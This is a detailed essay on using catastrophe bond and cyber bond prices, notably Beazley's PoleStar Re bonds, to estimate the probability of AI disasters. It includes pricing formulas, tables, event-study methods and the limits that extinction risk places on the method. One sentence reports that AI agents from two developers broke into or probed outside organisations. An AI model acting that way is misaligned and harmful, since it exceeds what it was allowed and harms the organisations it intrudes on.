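The hedge may also fail in a disaster. Nobody knows how far AI shares would fall, and some might rise if customers moved from the developer responsible to its competitors. If the developer isn't listed, the fund can't short its shares and would have to bet against its suppliers or partners. If share prices rise, possibly for years before any disaster, the share lenders will demand more cash, and a fund that runs short has to give up the hedge. Some catastrophe bond funds may not be allowed to short shares at all.

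### What the pricing studies found

Researchers have tried since the late 1990s to explain why some catastrophe bonds pay more than others. Lane (2000), in *Pricing Risk Transfer Transactions*, fitted a formula to 16 classes of bonds issued between March 1999 and March 2000:

load = 0.55 × (chance of any loss)^0.495 × (share of principal lost when there is a loss)^0.574.

The formula explained 84% of the variation in loads, after an adjustment for the small sample. Because the first exponent is about a half, a bond with four times the chance of a loss has only about twice the load. The multiple is therefore much higher for safer bonds. The multiples below are calculated from Lane's figures for three classes of one bond, Atlas Re, which the reinsurer SCOR sold in March 2000.

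| Atlas Re | Expected loss | Spread | Multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class A | 0.11% | 2.74% | 25 |
| Class B | 0.23% | 3.75% | 16 |
| Class C | 3.24% | 14.19% | 4.4 |

All three classes had the same sponsor and date, so neither can explain the differences. An agency that applied Class C's multiple of 4.4 to Class A would get an expected loss of 0.63%, almost six times the modeller's figure.

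Lane's formula avoids this mistake because it solves for the load and the expected loss together. If an AI bond pays all or nothing, the share lost is 1, and the agency needs the p that satisfies

p + 0.55 × p^0.495 = 0.12.

The answer is about 2.7%, assuming investors would treat AI in 2026 as they treated earthquakes and storms in 1999. The formula was not stable even from one year to the next. Lane found that the exponent on the share lost had been around 2.2 in 1998, when he had fewer bonds. Two bonds in his sample also had nearly the same chance and severity of loss but different loads, 5.5% on Mosaic 2B from March 1999 and 11% on Class C of Atlas Re.

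Later studies had more data. Braun (2012), in *Determinants of the cat bond spread at issuance*, ran linear regressions on 356 bonds issued between 1997 and 2011. Besides the expected loss, four things affected the spread: the territory covered, the sponsor, reinsurance prices at the time, and the spread on BB-rated corporate bonds. The bond's size, term, trigger type and disaster type made no clear difference. Braun (2016), in *Pricing in the Primary Market for Cat Bonds*, extended the data to the end of 2012 and confirmed that the expected loss mattered most. A later study with almost the same title, *Pricing in the Primary Market for CAT bonds*, found much the same influences in 1,087 classes of bonds issued up to March 2020.

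An AI bond's wording still matters because it changes the expected loss. The result on triggers does not capture this effect because Braun's regressions already take the expected loss into account.

How much of the variation in spreads the expected loss explains depends heavily on the method. *A random forest based approach for predicting spreads* (Makariou, Barrieu and Chen, 2020) used information from the sale documents of bonds issued from December 2009 to May 2018 to predict the spreads of bonds not used to fit the models. A linear regression explained 47% of the variation. A random forest, which averages many decision trees and can capture curved relationships and combinations of factors, explained 93%. The expected loss was only one of the inputs, so on its own it probably explains less than half of the variation in a linear model.

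Newer work also supports a nonlinear relationship between expected loss and spread. *Unveiling Nonlinear Dynamics in Catastrophe Bond Pricing* (2024) applied another machine-learning method to bonds issued from 1999 to March 2021. Expected loss was again a primary factor, and the effects of expected loss, bond size and reinsurance prices were all nonlinear. Horky, Lucey and colleagues (2025), in *When Reputation Meets Disaster*, compared ten machine-learning models on 702 bonds from 101 sponsors and found that most of them beat linear regression. They also found that large, experienced sponsors and underwriters got lower spreads, mainly on the less risky bonds.

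### How spreads halved in three years

Catastrophe bonds paid investors about 11% above Treasuries in early 2023 and about 5.2% in February 2026, according to a Swiss Re analysis reported by Bloomberg. Spreads had jumped after Hurricane Ian hit Florida in September 2022. Andy Palmer of Swiss Re attributed the later fall to new capital flowing into the market. Bloomberg gave the same explanation in its report on Fermat, which used a somewhat higher figure for early 2026.

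The fall in spreads over three years does not mean that hurricanes became half as likely. Artemis' *Catastrophe bond ILS market report Q1 2025* (2025) reports that spreads continued to fall while the average expected loss of new bonds stayed roughly the same as a year earlier. Artemis also reported that demand was so strong that quarter that sponsors enlarged 24 of 43 classes during marketing and shrank only one.

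For a bond with an expected loss of 2%, the fall in the spread from 11% to 5.2% reduces the multiple of spread to expected loss from 5.5 to 2.6. An agency that calculated the multiple in 2023 and still used it in 2026 would have estimated the expected loss at 0.95% and concluded that the danger had halved.

*Do CAT Bond Yields Predict Future Catastrophic Events?* uses weekly market averages from October 2010 to December 2024. The spread ranged from 3.3% to 11.3% over that period, while the expected loss stayed between 1.05% and 2.47%. Tomunen estimated what investors charged for one standard unit of catastrophe risk in each year from 2003 to 2018, and the highest figure was more than seven times the lowest. Early in that period, the charge rose sharply after disasters. Later, it responded less to disasters as the specialist funds gained access to more capital.

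A bad hurricane season could raise the spread on an AI bond by several points, even if investors had learned nothing new about AI, because the same funds would have lost money in Florida. *Pricing Dynamics in Catastrophe Bond Issuance* (Makariou, Chen and Barrieu, 2026) examines how the timing of a sale and market conditions affect spreads. An agency would need to remove this effect before estimating a probability from the spread.

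### Choosing a multiple

StrategicRISK's *Market-based catastrophe risk price found to be 2.69 times the expected loss* reports a long-run average multiple that Lane and Olivier Mahul calculated from about 250 bonds. The table compares it with other multiples, including some calculated from spreads and expected losses given above.

| Bonds | Multiple |
| --- | --- |
| World Bank pandemic bonds, 2017 | 1.5 and 1.9 |
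| Pool Re's Baltic PCC bonds (terrorism in Britain) | about 2.2 to 2.3, unconfirmed |
| Lane and Mahul's long-run average | 2.7 |
| Weekly market averages, 2010–2024 | 3.0 |
| Tomunen's 675 bonds | 3.2 |
| Average for 2023 | 4.5 |
| Residential Re (the insurer USAA), 1999 | 8.4 |
| Atlas Re Class A, 2000 | 25 |

Terrorism risk is closer to AI risk than hurricane risk is, because people cause terrorism and, as with AI, modellers have few past losses to work from. An agency should check the figure for Pool Re's bonds against the sale documents before relying on it.

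The next table applies several multiples to a 12% spread.

| Multiple | Expected loss | Equivalent to one total loss every |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6% | 17 years |
| 3 | 4% | 25 years |
| 5 | 2.4% | 42 years |
| 8.5 | 1.4% | 71 years |

The highest estimate is more than four times the lowest, and all four multiples are within the range investors have accepted on real bonds. Reti and Weil assume that investors would want more for an unfamiliar risk, which favours the lower half of the table. The evidence for the upper half is the pandemic bonds, for which a modeller had supplied an expected loss.

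A sensible agency would report the whole range. If it has to give one figure, it should choose the multiple before it sees the spread. Otherwise, officials who already think AI is dangerous could pick 2, and those who think it is safe could pick 8.5.

### Changes over time and gaps between developers

A change in the spread can be easier to interpret than its level. Suppose investors always charge twice as much for novelty as the agency thinks they do. The agency's estimate of the probability will be wrong every year, but its estimate of the change in probability from one year to the next may still be about right.

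The agency can compare the AI bond with hurricane bonds over the same period to avoid mistaking the effect of capital flows for a change in risk. In the invented figures below, the AI bond has a multiple of 5 in the first year, and the agency assumes the multiple later moves in proportion to hurricane spreads.

| | First year | Second year, only capital changes | Second year, AI risk rises too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
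| Spread on hurricane bonds | 6% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Spread on the AI bond | 12% | 9% | 12% |
| Multiple on the AI bond | 5 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Expected loss on the AI bond | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.2% |

In the last column, the AI spread hasn't moved, but the expected loss has risen by a third. New capital has hidden the increase.

This comparison works only if the funds treat the two kinds of bond alike. Bonds on risks that diversify a fund's portfolio had traditionally paid less than bonds on the main risks, such as Florida hurricanes. But in Artemis' *Diversifying spreads and normalised valuations reshape cat bond market in 2025*, Florian Steiger of Icosa Investments reported that they paid as much or more that year. An AI bond would also diversify a fund's portfolio, so a similar shift could raise its spread relative to hurricane bonds without any news about AI. The agency should compare the AI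 bond with several groups of bonds. It should also watch AI share prices, because investors who have just lost money on AI stocks may want a higher return for taking any AI risk.

The other useful comparison is between developers whose bonds have the same terms and sell on the same day. Suppose one developer's bond sells at a spread of 12% and another's at 9%. If both bonds have the same multiple, the first developer's expected loss is a third higher than the second's, whether that multiple is 2 or 5.

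Lane's formula suggests that safer bonds have higher multiples (the spread divided by the expected loss). For all-or-nothing bonds, it converts a 12% spread into an expected loss of 2.7% and a 9% spread into 1.7%, so the developer with the 12% spread is about 60% riskier. If this pattern holds for AI, spreads understate the relative difference in risk between a careful developer and a careless one.

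The gap can also reflect things other than safety. Chatoro, Mitra and colleagues (2022) studied 794 bonds from 101 issuers and attributed 26% of the variation in prices to the issuer, separately from the features of each bond. A developer on its third bond might pay less than a newcomer because investors know its name and its documents. Developers may also differ in how much a disaster would hurt the stock market. If a failure at a giant listed company would pull down every AI share, but one at a small private company would not, investors will demand a higher spread from the giant even if the two are equally likely to fail.

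The agency can also track how the gap changes over time. If one developer has paid 1 point more than another for three years and suddenly has to pay 4 points more, its reputation among bond investors is unlikely to explain the jump, unless something has damaged that reputation. Without such an event, the agency would have good reason to send in inspectors before trying to work out the exact probability.

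### Where the expected loss would come from

All of these methods rely on bonds whose expected loss a modeller has already estimated. Tomunen reports that three firms had modelled virtually every bond in the market, and that more and more sponsors were skipping the credit rating because investors considered the modeller's output enough.

He divides a catastrophe model into four parts. An AI version would need all of them:

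- The hazard part lists possible disasters and how often each occurs. For hurricanes, scientists build it from research on storms. For AI, it would be a list of scenarios with probabilities supplied by experts.
- The inventory part records what could be damaged. Hurricane modellers use the location and construction of insured buildings. An AI modeller would need to know which companies depend on which models and computer systems.
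- The engineering part turns an event into damage, such as a given wind speed destroying half of a wooden building. For AI, there is little to calibrate it with.
- The financial part applies the terms of the contract. This is no harder for AI than for hurricanes.

Scenario exercises can help estimate the damage from an AI disaster. Carpenter and colleagues propose copying the US Treasury's terrorism exercise for AI. That exercise has been compulsory for most relevant insurers since 2017, and at least 90% of them respond. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, total losses exceeded $240 billion. The programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. But Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that AI disasters might be much larger than most terrorist attacks, and that one could set off others, which makes even the damage hard to estimate.

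The probabilities would still come from expert judgement, and the way a modeller combines the experts' answers can matter as much as the answers. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of a payout at 0.2%, 1% and 5%. The average is about 2% and the median is 1%. If the bond pays all or nothing and investors want a spread of 5 times the expected loss, the spread will be about 10% if the modeller publishes the average and 5% if the modeller publishes the median. An agency that divides the spread by 5 will only get back the figure the modeller chose to publish, and will learn nothing from the investors.

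Existing bonds suggest that this danger is real. Makariou, Barrieu and Chen found that a computer can predict 93% of the variation in spreads from the sale documents, which leaves little for investors' private research to explain. The remaining 7% isn't a strict limit on the influence of that research, because investors' opinions could also affect the general level of spreads or agree with what the documents imply.

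A better test is whether spreads help to predict disasters. Chang, Wang and Yu, in *Catastrophe bond spread and hurricane arrival frequency*, added spreads to a hurricane forecast based on climate variables and reduced its errors by about 3%. *Do CAT Bond Yields Predict Future Catastrophic Events?* also found a weak relationship. When spreads were 1 point higher, US disaster losses two weeks later tended to be about $1.6 billion higher, but the effect disappeared beyond six weeks. The hurricane season may explain some of this effect. The study controls for the time of year with a week number, which can only capture a steady rise or fall in losses through the year, whereas the largest losses cluster around September. Even if we accept both results, they suggest that hurricane investors know only a little more than the forecasters, despite decades of experience in this market.

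Investors in an AI bond might add more of their own judgment to the price, because they would have no established model to defer to. But an agency could not easily tell when they had. If the modeller puts the expected loss at 2% and the bond sells at a spread of 12% instead of the expected 10%, investors may think the expected loss is really 2.4%, or they may agree with the modeller and want a spread of six times the expected loss instead of five.

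The agency could find out how much investors rely on the modeller by asking the bank to collect bids twice, once before and once after the modeller publishes its figure. Some funds might refuse to bid without a figure, and early bids would mean little unless the bank could hold investors to at least a small purchase. Suppose the first bids range from 5% to 30%, and the second all fall between 9% and 11%, close to five times the modeller's figure of 2%. The agency would learn more about what investors themselves believed from the scattered first bids than from the final price, even though the final price would look precise.

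## What cyber catastrophe bonds show about pricing AI risk

An agency can try these methods on the real prices of cyber catastrophe bonds, which cover very large losses from cyberattacks and computer failures. People cause most of this risk, insurers have few past losses to learn from, and AI can increase the risk. Unlike an AI bond, a cyber bond comes with a modeller's expected loss, so the agency can estimate the expected loss from the spread and check it against the modeller's figure.

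### The market since 2023

Beazley, a London insurer with a large cyber business, sold the first cyber catastrophe bond in January 2023. It sold $81.5 million of these bonds privately that year, according to InsurTech Insights' *Beazley Successfully Wraps Up Debut 144A Cyber Catastrophe Bond Closure*. The insurer AXIS then raised $75 million through Long Walk Re, the first cyber catastrophe bond sold under Rule 144A, a US rule that lets large institutions resell securities to each other without a full public registration. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry research body, reports that the market has since moved towards Rule 144A bonds because they are easier to sell and resell.

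Beazley's 144A bonds are called PoleStar Re. Beazley sold $140 million of them in December 2023, $160 million in May 2024, and $210 million that September. The fourth, PoleStar Re 2026-1, raised $300 million in December 2025 and was the largest cyber bond up to then. All four have indemnity triggers and cover each event separately, so investors lose money only if a single event costs Beazley more than the attachment point, no matter how much it loses in total on smaller events.

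Most of the available cyber bond prices are for Beazley's risk, because few other companies have sponsored these bonds. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* reports that Chubb and Hannover Re renewed theirs in 2025 and 2026, that AXIS and Swiss Re did not, and that no new sponsor entered the market. In July 2026, cyber bonds made up 1.3% of the outstanding catastrophe bond market.

| PoleStar Re bond | Sold | Size | Beazley's losses covered | Expected loss | Spread | Multiple |
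| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024-1 | December 2023 | $140 million | $500–800 million | 1.26% | 13% | 10.3 |
| 2024-3 | September 2024 | $210 million | $800 million–1.2 billion | about 0.9% | about 10% | 11.3 |
| 2026-1 Class A | December 2025 | $140 million | $1–1.4 billion | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |
| 2026-1 Class B | December 2025 | $100 million | $600 million–1 billion | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
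| 2026-1 Class C | December 2025 | $60 million | $500–600 million | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |

Two rows call for caution because they use price guidance. The 13% for 2024-1 is the guidance on the day of pricing, from Artemis' *Beazley lifts target for PoleStar Re cyber cat bond to $140m*. For 2024-3, the spread is the midpoint of the opening range of 9.5% to 10.5% in Insurance Insider ILS's *Beazley seeks $75mn with third PoleStar Re cyber cat bond* (2024), and the multiple comes from Singh (2024), in *Beazley secures $210mn with third PoleStar Re cyber bond*. Dividing the spread by the multiple gives the expected loss of about 0.9%.

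### PoleStar Re 2026-1 in detail

Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* (2025) gives the modelled chance that a single event reaches each layer. In any year, there is a 2.33% chance of an event that costs Beazley more than $500 million, a 1.81% chance of one above $600 million, and a 0.98% chance (about once a century) of one above $1 billion.

The bonds cover only a share of each layer. If one attack cost Beazley $800 million, Class C investors would lose all of their $60 million. Class B investors would lose $50 million of their $100 million, because the loss would reach halfway through their layer. Class A investors would lose nothing. The total payout would be $110 million.

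Beazley pays investors $25.1 million a year for all three classes and can expect to recover $3.7 million a year on average, so the multiple for the whole bond is 6.8. Investors were keen to buy on these terms. Beazley set out to raise $200 million and raised $300 million, and Artemis' *Beazley secures the biggest cyber cat bond so far* reports that all three spreads came in below the middle of their initial ranges. Two years earlier, the spread guidance on PoleStar Re 2024-1 had risen from 12–13% to 13%.

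The three classes have the same sponsor, date, modeller and wording, so comparing them shows the effect of risk on the spread better than almost any comparison between separate bonds. By the modeller's figures, Class C is two and a half times as risky as Class A, but its spread is only one and a half times as high. Lane found the same pattern in the bonds of 1999 and 2000. An agency that charged AI developers in proportion to their spreads might therefore charge the most dangerous ones too little.

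### Estimating the risk without the modeller

The table shows what an agency would have concluded from three of the methods in the last section if it had seen the three spreads but not the modeller's figures. The results for Lane's formula assume that the agency also knows what share of principal an average payout would take.

| Method | Class A | Class B | Class C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-run average multiple of 2.7 | 2.6% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
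| Multiple of 10.3, from PoleStar Re 2024-1 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Lane's formula from 2000 | 1.1% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Modeller's expected loss | 0.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |

The long-run multiple overstates the risk by a factor of about two to three. The multiple from Beazley's earlier bond gives an estimate close to the modeller's figure for Class A but only half of it for Class C. Lane's formula is the most accurate, with errors of about 8% to 37%.

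Lane's formula did well partly by luck. He fitted it to bonds sold a quarter of a century earlier, and market spreads have risen and fallen a great deal since. In December 2025, hurricane spreads were low while cyber spreads were still high for their risk. A formula fitted only to that year's hurricane bonds would probably have given higher expected losses for the cyber bonds, and so larger errors.

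The test also shows only how well an agency can recover the modeller's estimate, which investors already had when they bid. The Royal Gazette's *Beazley secures $300m cyber cat bond in Bermuda vehicle* names Moody's RMS as the modeller, with a second opinion from its competitor CyberCube. Every row of the table would be unchanged if both were wrong by a factor of three.

Repayment of the bonds does not settle how risky they were either. The Bermuda Stock Exchange's *Delisting of PoleStar Re Ltd Series 2024-1* (2026) records that the first PoleStar bond matured on 7 January 2026. But a two-year bond with a 6% yearly chance of a payout would still finish without one 88% of the time.

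### How much investors charge for a new risk

PoleStar Re 2024-1 and Class B of 2026-1 have almost the same expected loss and cover overlapping layers of the same insurer's losses. Between the two bonds, the multiple fell by a third in two years, from 10.3 to 6.9. PoleStar Re 2024-3 and Class A of 2026-1 match less closely, and the multiple fell by about a quarter between them.

This fall in the cyber multiple could be entirely due to new capital, which pushed down spreads across the catastrophe bond market over roughly the same years. Artemis credits investors' growing comfort with cyber risk, and they had had time to study Beazley's contract. But the fall alone isn't enough to show that investors now charge less for novelty.

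Comparing cyber with terrorism is another way to gauge the novelty charge. Pool Re, the British terrorism reinsurer, sold a bond in 2026 with a spread of 5.5% and a multiple of 2.18, according to Artemis' *Pool Re secures £100m of terrorism retro*. That implies an expected loss of about 2.5%. Class C of the Beazley bond has a smaller expected loss, 2.05%, but pays nearly twice the spread. At Pool Re's multiple, it would have paid 4.5%, so investors wanted 6 points more for cyber risk than for terrorism risk with the same expected loss.

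Novelty is probably not the main reason for this gap. Pool Re's first bond, in 2019, also had a multiple of 2.18, even though terrorism was then about as unfamiliar to these investors as cyber was in 2023. The World Bank's pandemic bonds had multiples below 2 when they were first sold.

S&P suggests other reasons. Investors are still unsure how bad an extreme cyber event could be. Cyber claims also develop slowly, so after a large attack investors may have to wait a long time for their collateral while Beazley works out its losses. Suppose Class B investors waited two years to get back $100 million in full. If they could have earned 5 percentage points a year above Treasury bills elsewhere, and the bond paid no spread during the wait, the delay would cost them $10 million. This problem would be worse for an AI bond whose payout depended on a court ruling.

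A major cyberattack might also hurt share prices more than a terrorist attack in one British city. If so, part of the 6 points pays investors for the risk of losing money on the bond when their shares are also falling.

These bonds on unfamiliar risks support almost any multiple of expected loss from 1.5 to 11. For an AI bond with an expected loss of 2%, that means a spread between 3% and 22%. The $10 million a year that Reti and Weil thought a developer might pay would buy about $330 million of cover at a 3% spread, but $45 million at 22%. Reti and Weil's range of 4 to 6 fits the riskiest Beazley class in 2025, but the first buyers of a 144A PoleStar bond wanted about twice that multiple.

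### Why sponsors stayed away in 2026

S&P counted one new cyber deal from January to early July 2026, Hannover Re's $35 million cloud-outage bond. It made up 0.19% of all the catastrophe bonds and related securities issued that year. In September, Evans (2026) reported in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* that nobody had yet sold a 144A cyber bond that year. Both counts can be correct if Hannover Re placed its bond privately.

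S&P thinks sponsors had little need for the bonds. Reinsurers were offering plenty of cyber cover at falling prices, and cyber insurance was still profitable, so an insurer could usually get cover more cheaply from reinsurers than from bond investors. Another reason is that Beazley times its bonds to renew in January, so it would normally sell them late in the year, and its 2026-1 bond already provided cover to the end of 2028.

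A regulator could easily misread a gap like this. Reti and Weil suggested that a failure to sell AI bonds might reveal a high risk. Cyber bonds stopped appearing during a year of alarming news about AI, but the cause seems to have been a surplus of cheap reinsurance. S&P expects insurers to turn to bonds if losses rise and reinsurers become more selective, so a regulator might see more bonds as the danger increases.

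S&P earns fees from rating insurers, which may make it slower to predict trouble for them. But its account does not assume that the risk is small. It warns that AI makes attacks cheaper and faster, and that continued price-cutting could push cyber insurers into losses.

Sponsors are also starting to combine cyber with other risks. In August 2026, *Lockton Re executes ILW covering property cat and cyber risks* (Evans, 2026) described what Lockton Re believes is the first industry-loss warranty to cover property catastrophe and cyber risks under one limit. An industry-loss warranty pays out when the whole insurance industry's losses from an event pass a threshold. The spread on such a deal would be hard to use as a price for cyber risk alone. If a bond with a hurricane expected loss of 2% and a cyber expected loss of 1% sold at a spread of 9%, the cyber part could account for 3 points or for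 5, depending on how much investors wanted for the hurricane risk.

### Whether AI news moved the prices

Two kinds of AI news in 2026 should have interested holders of cyber bonds. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. From July to September, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into or probed outside organisations.

Sale prices cannot show how investors reacted, because Beazley sold one bond in December 2025 and did not announce another until 23 November 2026. Dealers' quotes could be used instead, but funds and brokers mostly keep them private, and no published series of quotes shows whether prices moved.

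Public comment came mainly from firms with a commercial interest. In July, Willard (2026) attributed the claim in the title *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence* to the investment manager Man Group. A manager that holds these bonds, or hopes to attract clients to them, gains if investors stay calm. The claim is still plausible, because the bonds are triggered only by a single enormous event. But it concerns how the contracts are designed, so even if it is right, it is weak evidence of whether Mythos made cyberattacks more dangerous.

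CyberCube's Brittany Baker told Evans in September that investors would eventually return to cyber and that AI risk would be a factor in future. CyberCube sells cyber risk models and gave the second opinion on Beazley's bonds, so it benefits when sponsors issue more cyber bonds.

The price of ordinary cyber insurance gives stronger evidence, because Beazley gave up business to act on its opinion. City AM's *Profit slides as Beazley eyes Bermuda amid Zurich £8bn takeover* (2026) reported in March that Beazley had deliberately pulled back from the US cyber market as "the cyber threat environment became ever more dangerous". Average renewal prices there were falling, and Beazley said it would not cut its own to match. Beazley pulled back before the announcement of Mythos Preview, so it was not reacting to that model. Its decision shows that the price of cover can fall while one of the best-informed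 sellers thinks the risk is rising.

Cybersecurity shares trade every day and would react much faster, but their prices reflect the companies' expected profits rather than the risk of a disaster. If a new model can find software flaws by itself, shares in a security company might fall because customers expect to need its products less, or rise because customers expect more attacks. An agency that took a fall in these shares as a sign of greater danger could be wrong, since the danger might have decreased.

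### The fifth PoleStar bond

The bond Beazley announced in November offers the best chance of a before-and-after comparison. Artemis' *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (2026) gives a target of $200 million or more. Reports up to early December did not give the bond's layers, expected losses or final spreads, so nobody outside the deal could yet compare its multiples with the previous year's.

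Once the terms are public, an agency should find the new class whose expected loss is closest to that of a 2025 class, then adjust for the change in hurricane spreads, as in the last section. If hurricane spreads had fallen by a quarter over the year, a class as risky as Class B should pay about 6.75% instead of 9%. If it still paid 9%, AI could be one reason.

The fall of a quarter is invented, but other bonds did sell at low spreads that winter. Safepoint (2026), a Florida insurer, announced in December that it had sold a hurricane bond at a spread of 3.25%, which it called the lowest ever for a specialist insurer like itself in that region. The bond covers a remote layer of losses and the announcement gives no expected loss, so the agency would need many more deals to measure how far spreads fell in general.

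Several changes at Beazley also complicate the comparison:

- Zurich has bought it. AM Best, a rating agency for insurers, expects Zurich to offer Beazley's subsidiaries significant reinsurance support from 2027. Beazley may then need fewer bonds, or refuse to pay a spread it would have accepted before.
- It has pulled back from US cyber insurance, so the new bond may cover a different set of customers.
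- It is helping to build a cyber fund in Bermuda, as Evans (2026), in *Beazley partnered with Integral ILS on new cyber ILS fund platform*, reported in August. If that fund bought PoleStar bonds, the sponsor's own partner would help to set the price.

A new model can also change the multiple even if investors' views stay the same. Moneycab's *Beazley, Gallagher Re und Munich Re erweitern Modell zur Bewertung von Cyberrisiken* reports that these three firms have extended their joint model of malware losses to include companies that lose business because of an outage at a supplier. If a similar change to the model behind a PoleStar bond raised its expected loss from 1.31% to 1.6%, and investors still wanted 9%, the multiple would drop from 6.9 to 5.6. An agency might wrongly conclude that investors had become less worried about the risk.

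### How to run an event study

An event study compares a price just before and just after a piece of news, and then asks whether the change is larger than usual. With access to dealers' records, an agency could run one on the cyber bonds in four steps:

1. Choose the events and the period around each before looking at any prices. For example, the period might run from five trading days before an announcement to ten days after it.
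2. Measure the change in the cyber spread over that period, using trades or firm offers where possible.
3. Subtract the change that the rest of the market would predict. If cyber spreads usually move by β points when hurricane spreads move by 1 point, then

   unexplained change = change in cyber spread − β × change in hurricane spread.

4. Compare the result with the unexplained changes in quiet periods of the same length.

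Suppose the spread on Class B rises from 9.0% to 9.9% after an announcement, while hurricane spreads rise by 0.2 points. If β is 1.5, the market-wide move accounts for 0.3 points of the rise and leaves 0.6 unexplained. If unexplained changes in quiet periods have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, a change of at least 0.6 in either direction would happen by chance about 13% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the unexplained change would have to be about 0.8 points before the agency could attribute it to the announcement.

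Whether investors would move the spread by 0.8 points depends on how they price extra risk. Suppose AI accounts for a fifth of Class B's expected loss and a new model doubles that part. The expected loss rises from 1.31% to 1.57%. Investors who kept the spread at the same multiple of expected loss would raise it by 1.8 points, and the agency would notice. Investors who added only the extra expected loss would raise the spread by 0.26 points, and the agency would miss the change even though those investors believed the risk from AI had doubled.

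A thin market makes this harder. Beazley had $670 million of 144A cyber bonds outstanding after the first one matured. If they traded as often as other catastrophe bonds did in early 2025, only $27 million to $40 million would change hands in six months, perhaps in a handful of trades. Without trades, a dealer may leave a quote unchanged for weeks. The study would then show no reaction to the announcement, and when the dealer finally updated the quote, the agency might attribute the change to some later event.

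A longer period would include the late update but also more unrelated news. Hugging Face and Anthropic made their disclosures two weeks apart, so month-long periods around them would overlap. Both disclosures came during hurricane season, when storms can also move cyber spreads. The agency also couldn't treat the three classes of one bond as separate tests, because the same investors and dealers would react to the same news about the same insurer.

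### What a flat price would mean

Suppose the agency obtained good quotes and found that cyber spreads had not moved in response to AI news all year. Investors might have considered the news and decided that the risk was unchanged. Or they might have expected AI to help defenders as much as attackers. S&P partly credits AI-driven defence with keeping losses down, because it detects attacks sooner. Both effects could be large and still cancel out in the price.

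The contract's terms could also explain the unchanged spread. If AI helped criminals carry out forty separate attacks that each cost Beazley $20 million, Beazley would lose $800 million but its bond investors would lose nothing. A single attack costing $800 million would cost those investors $110 million. Investors could therefore expect a wave of AI-assisted crime without demanding a higher spread. S&P and the Geneva Association both report that investors prefer bonds on rare, extreme events, so the bonds that are easiest to sell leave out losses from many smaller attacks.

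Another possibility is that few investors looked into the question. A $1 billion fund that held cyber bonds in proportion to their share of the market would have $13 million in them. If AI doubled an expected loss of 1.31%, the fund would lose an extra $170,000 a year on average. That is less than the $300,000 assumed earlier for assessing one AI bond, so the fund might reasonably wait for the modeller to update its figures.

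The agency can partly tell these explanations apart. To test for inattention, it can check whether dealers updated their quotes after the news and ask the largest funds whether they reviewed their positions. To test the effect of narrow terms, it can look at contracts that add up an insurer's losses over a whole year, which S&P reports that reinsurers increasingly sell for cyber. If the price of this cover rose after the news while bond prices stayed flat, investors and reinsurers would probably be expecting more attacks but not a single enormous one.

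Comparing a bond's layers can also help show whether investors are becoming more worried about moderate disasters or very large ones. If a new AI model added a 0.2% yearly chance of an event that cost Beazley more than $1.4 billion, the expected loss on each of the three classes of PoleStar Re 2026-1 would rise by 0.2 percentage points, an increase of about a quarter for Class A but only a tenth for Class C. If the model instead made events of $500 million to $600 million more likely, only Class C's expected loss would rise. An agency could make the same comparison for AI developers' bonds if it asked the developers to sell them in layers.

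## Disasters too large for a payout to matter

Selling bonds in layers shows how investors price the risk of larger disasters, but only up to the highest layer that somebody has paid for. Once a disaster exceeds that layer, investors lose no more on the bonds, however much larger it gets. They also have no reason to charge for the risk of a disaster that kills everyone, because they would have no use for money afterwards.

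### The payout cap

Reti and Weil, in AI Frontiers, expect the first AI bonds to hold $350 million to $500 million of collateral. If a $500 million bond pays in full, its investors lose $500 million whether the disaster did $1 billion or $10 trillion of damage. The payout covers half the damage in the first case and 0.005% in the second.

Suppose two developers each have a 2% yearly chance of a disaster that uses up such a bond. The first developer's disasters always cost $1 billion. One in twenty of the second developer's disasters costs $10 trillion, and the rest cost $1 billion. The average yearly damage is $20 million for the first developer and about $10 billion for the second, roughly 500 times as much. But bond investors' expected loss is 2% a year for both, so the two bonds should sell at nearly the same spread.

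Larger bonds would not solve this, because covering $10 trillion in full would take about 150 times as much collateral as the whole catastrophe bond market held in late 2026. A small bond with a very high trigger is more realistic. For example, a $50 million bond that paid only if damage passed $10 trillion would put a price on the risk of that much damage.

No developer would want such a bond for protection, so an agency would have to sponsor it for the information. The spread would also be hard to interpret. If the yearly chance of a payout were 0.01%, almost all of the spread would be load, which is what investors charge on top of the expected loss. The safest class of Atlas Re paid 2.74% on an expected loss of 0.11%. If an agency misjudged a load of that size by 0.1 percentage points, its error would be ten times the probability it wanted to measure.

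### Why the spread leaves out extinction

Let p be the yearly chance of an insured disaster in which investors lose all their principal but survive, and let e be the yearly chance of extinction. Assume a dollar is worth the same to investors in every case where they survive, and nothing if they don't.

For each dollar of principal, investors collect the spread s and can use it if they survive, which has a probability of 1 − e. The spread is therefore worth s × (1 − e) to them. They lose the dollar in an insured disaster, which costs them p on average. They also lose it in an extinction, but they would have had no use for it, so this adds nothing to the cost. They are just willing to buy when

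s × (1 − e) = p,

which gives

s = p / (1 − e).

This is the risk-neutral probability of the insured disaster, the chance the price would imply if investors wanted no reward for bearing risk. The table shows it for p = 2%.

| Chance of extinction (e) | Chance of either disaster | Spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2% | 2.00% |
| 1% | 3% | 2.02% |
| 10% | 12% | 2.22% |

The chance of a terrible year rises sixfold from the top row to the bottom, while the spread rises by about a ninth. The spread rises because the formula gives the chance of an insured disaster on condition that humanity survives the year, which goes from 2 in 100 to 2 in 90, and not because it includes a charge for extinction.

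The spread can even fall as the danger grows. Suppose investors put the chance of an insured disaster at 2%, then learn that half of these disasters would escalate and kill everyone. p and e are then both 1%, so the spread drops from 2.00% to 1.01%, and an agency would probably conclude that AI had become safer.

An AI developer won't pay for cover against extinction, because extinction would leave no victims to sue it and no shareholders to protect. Governments can't step in as they do after other disasters because, as Trout notes, they too are judgment-proof against existential risk.

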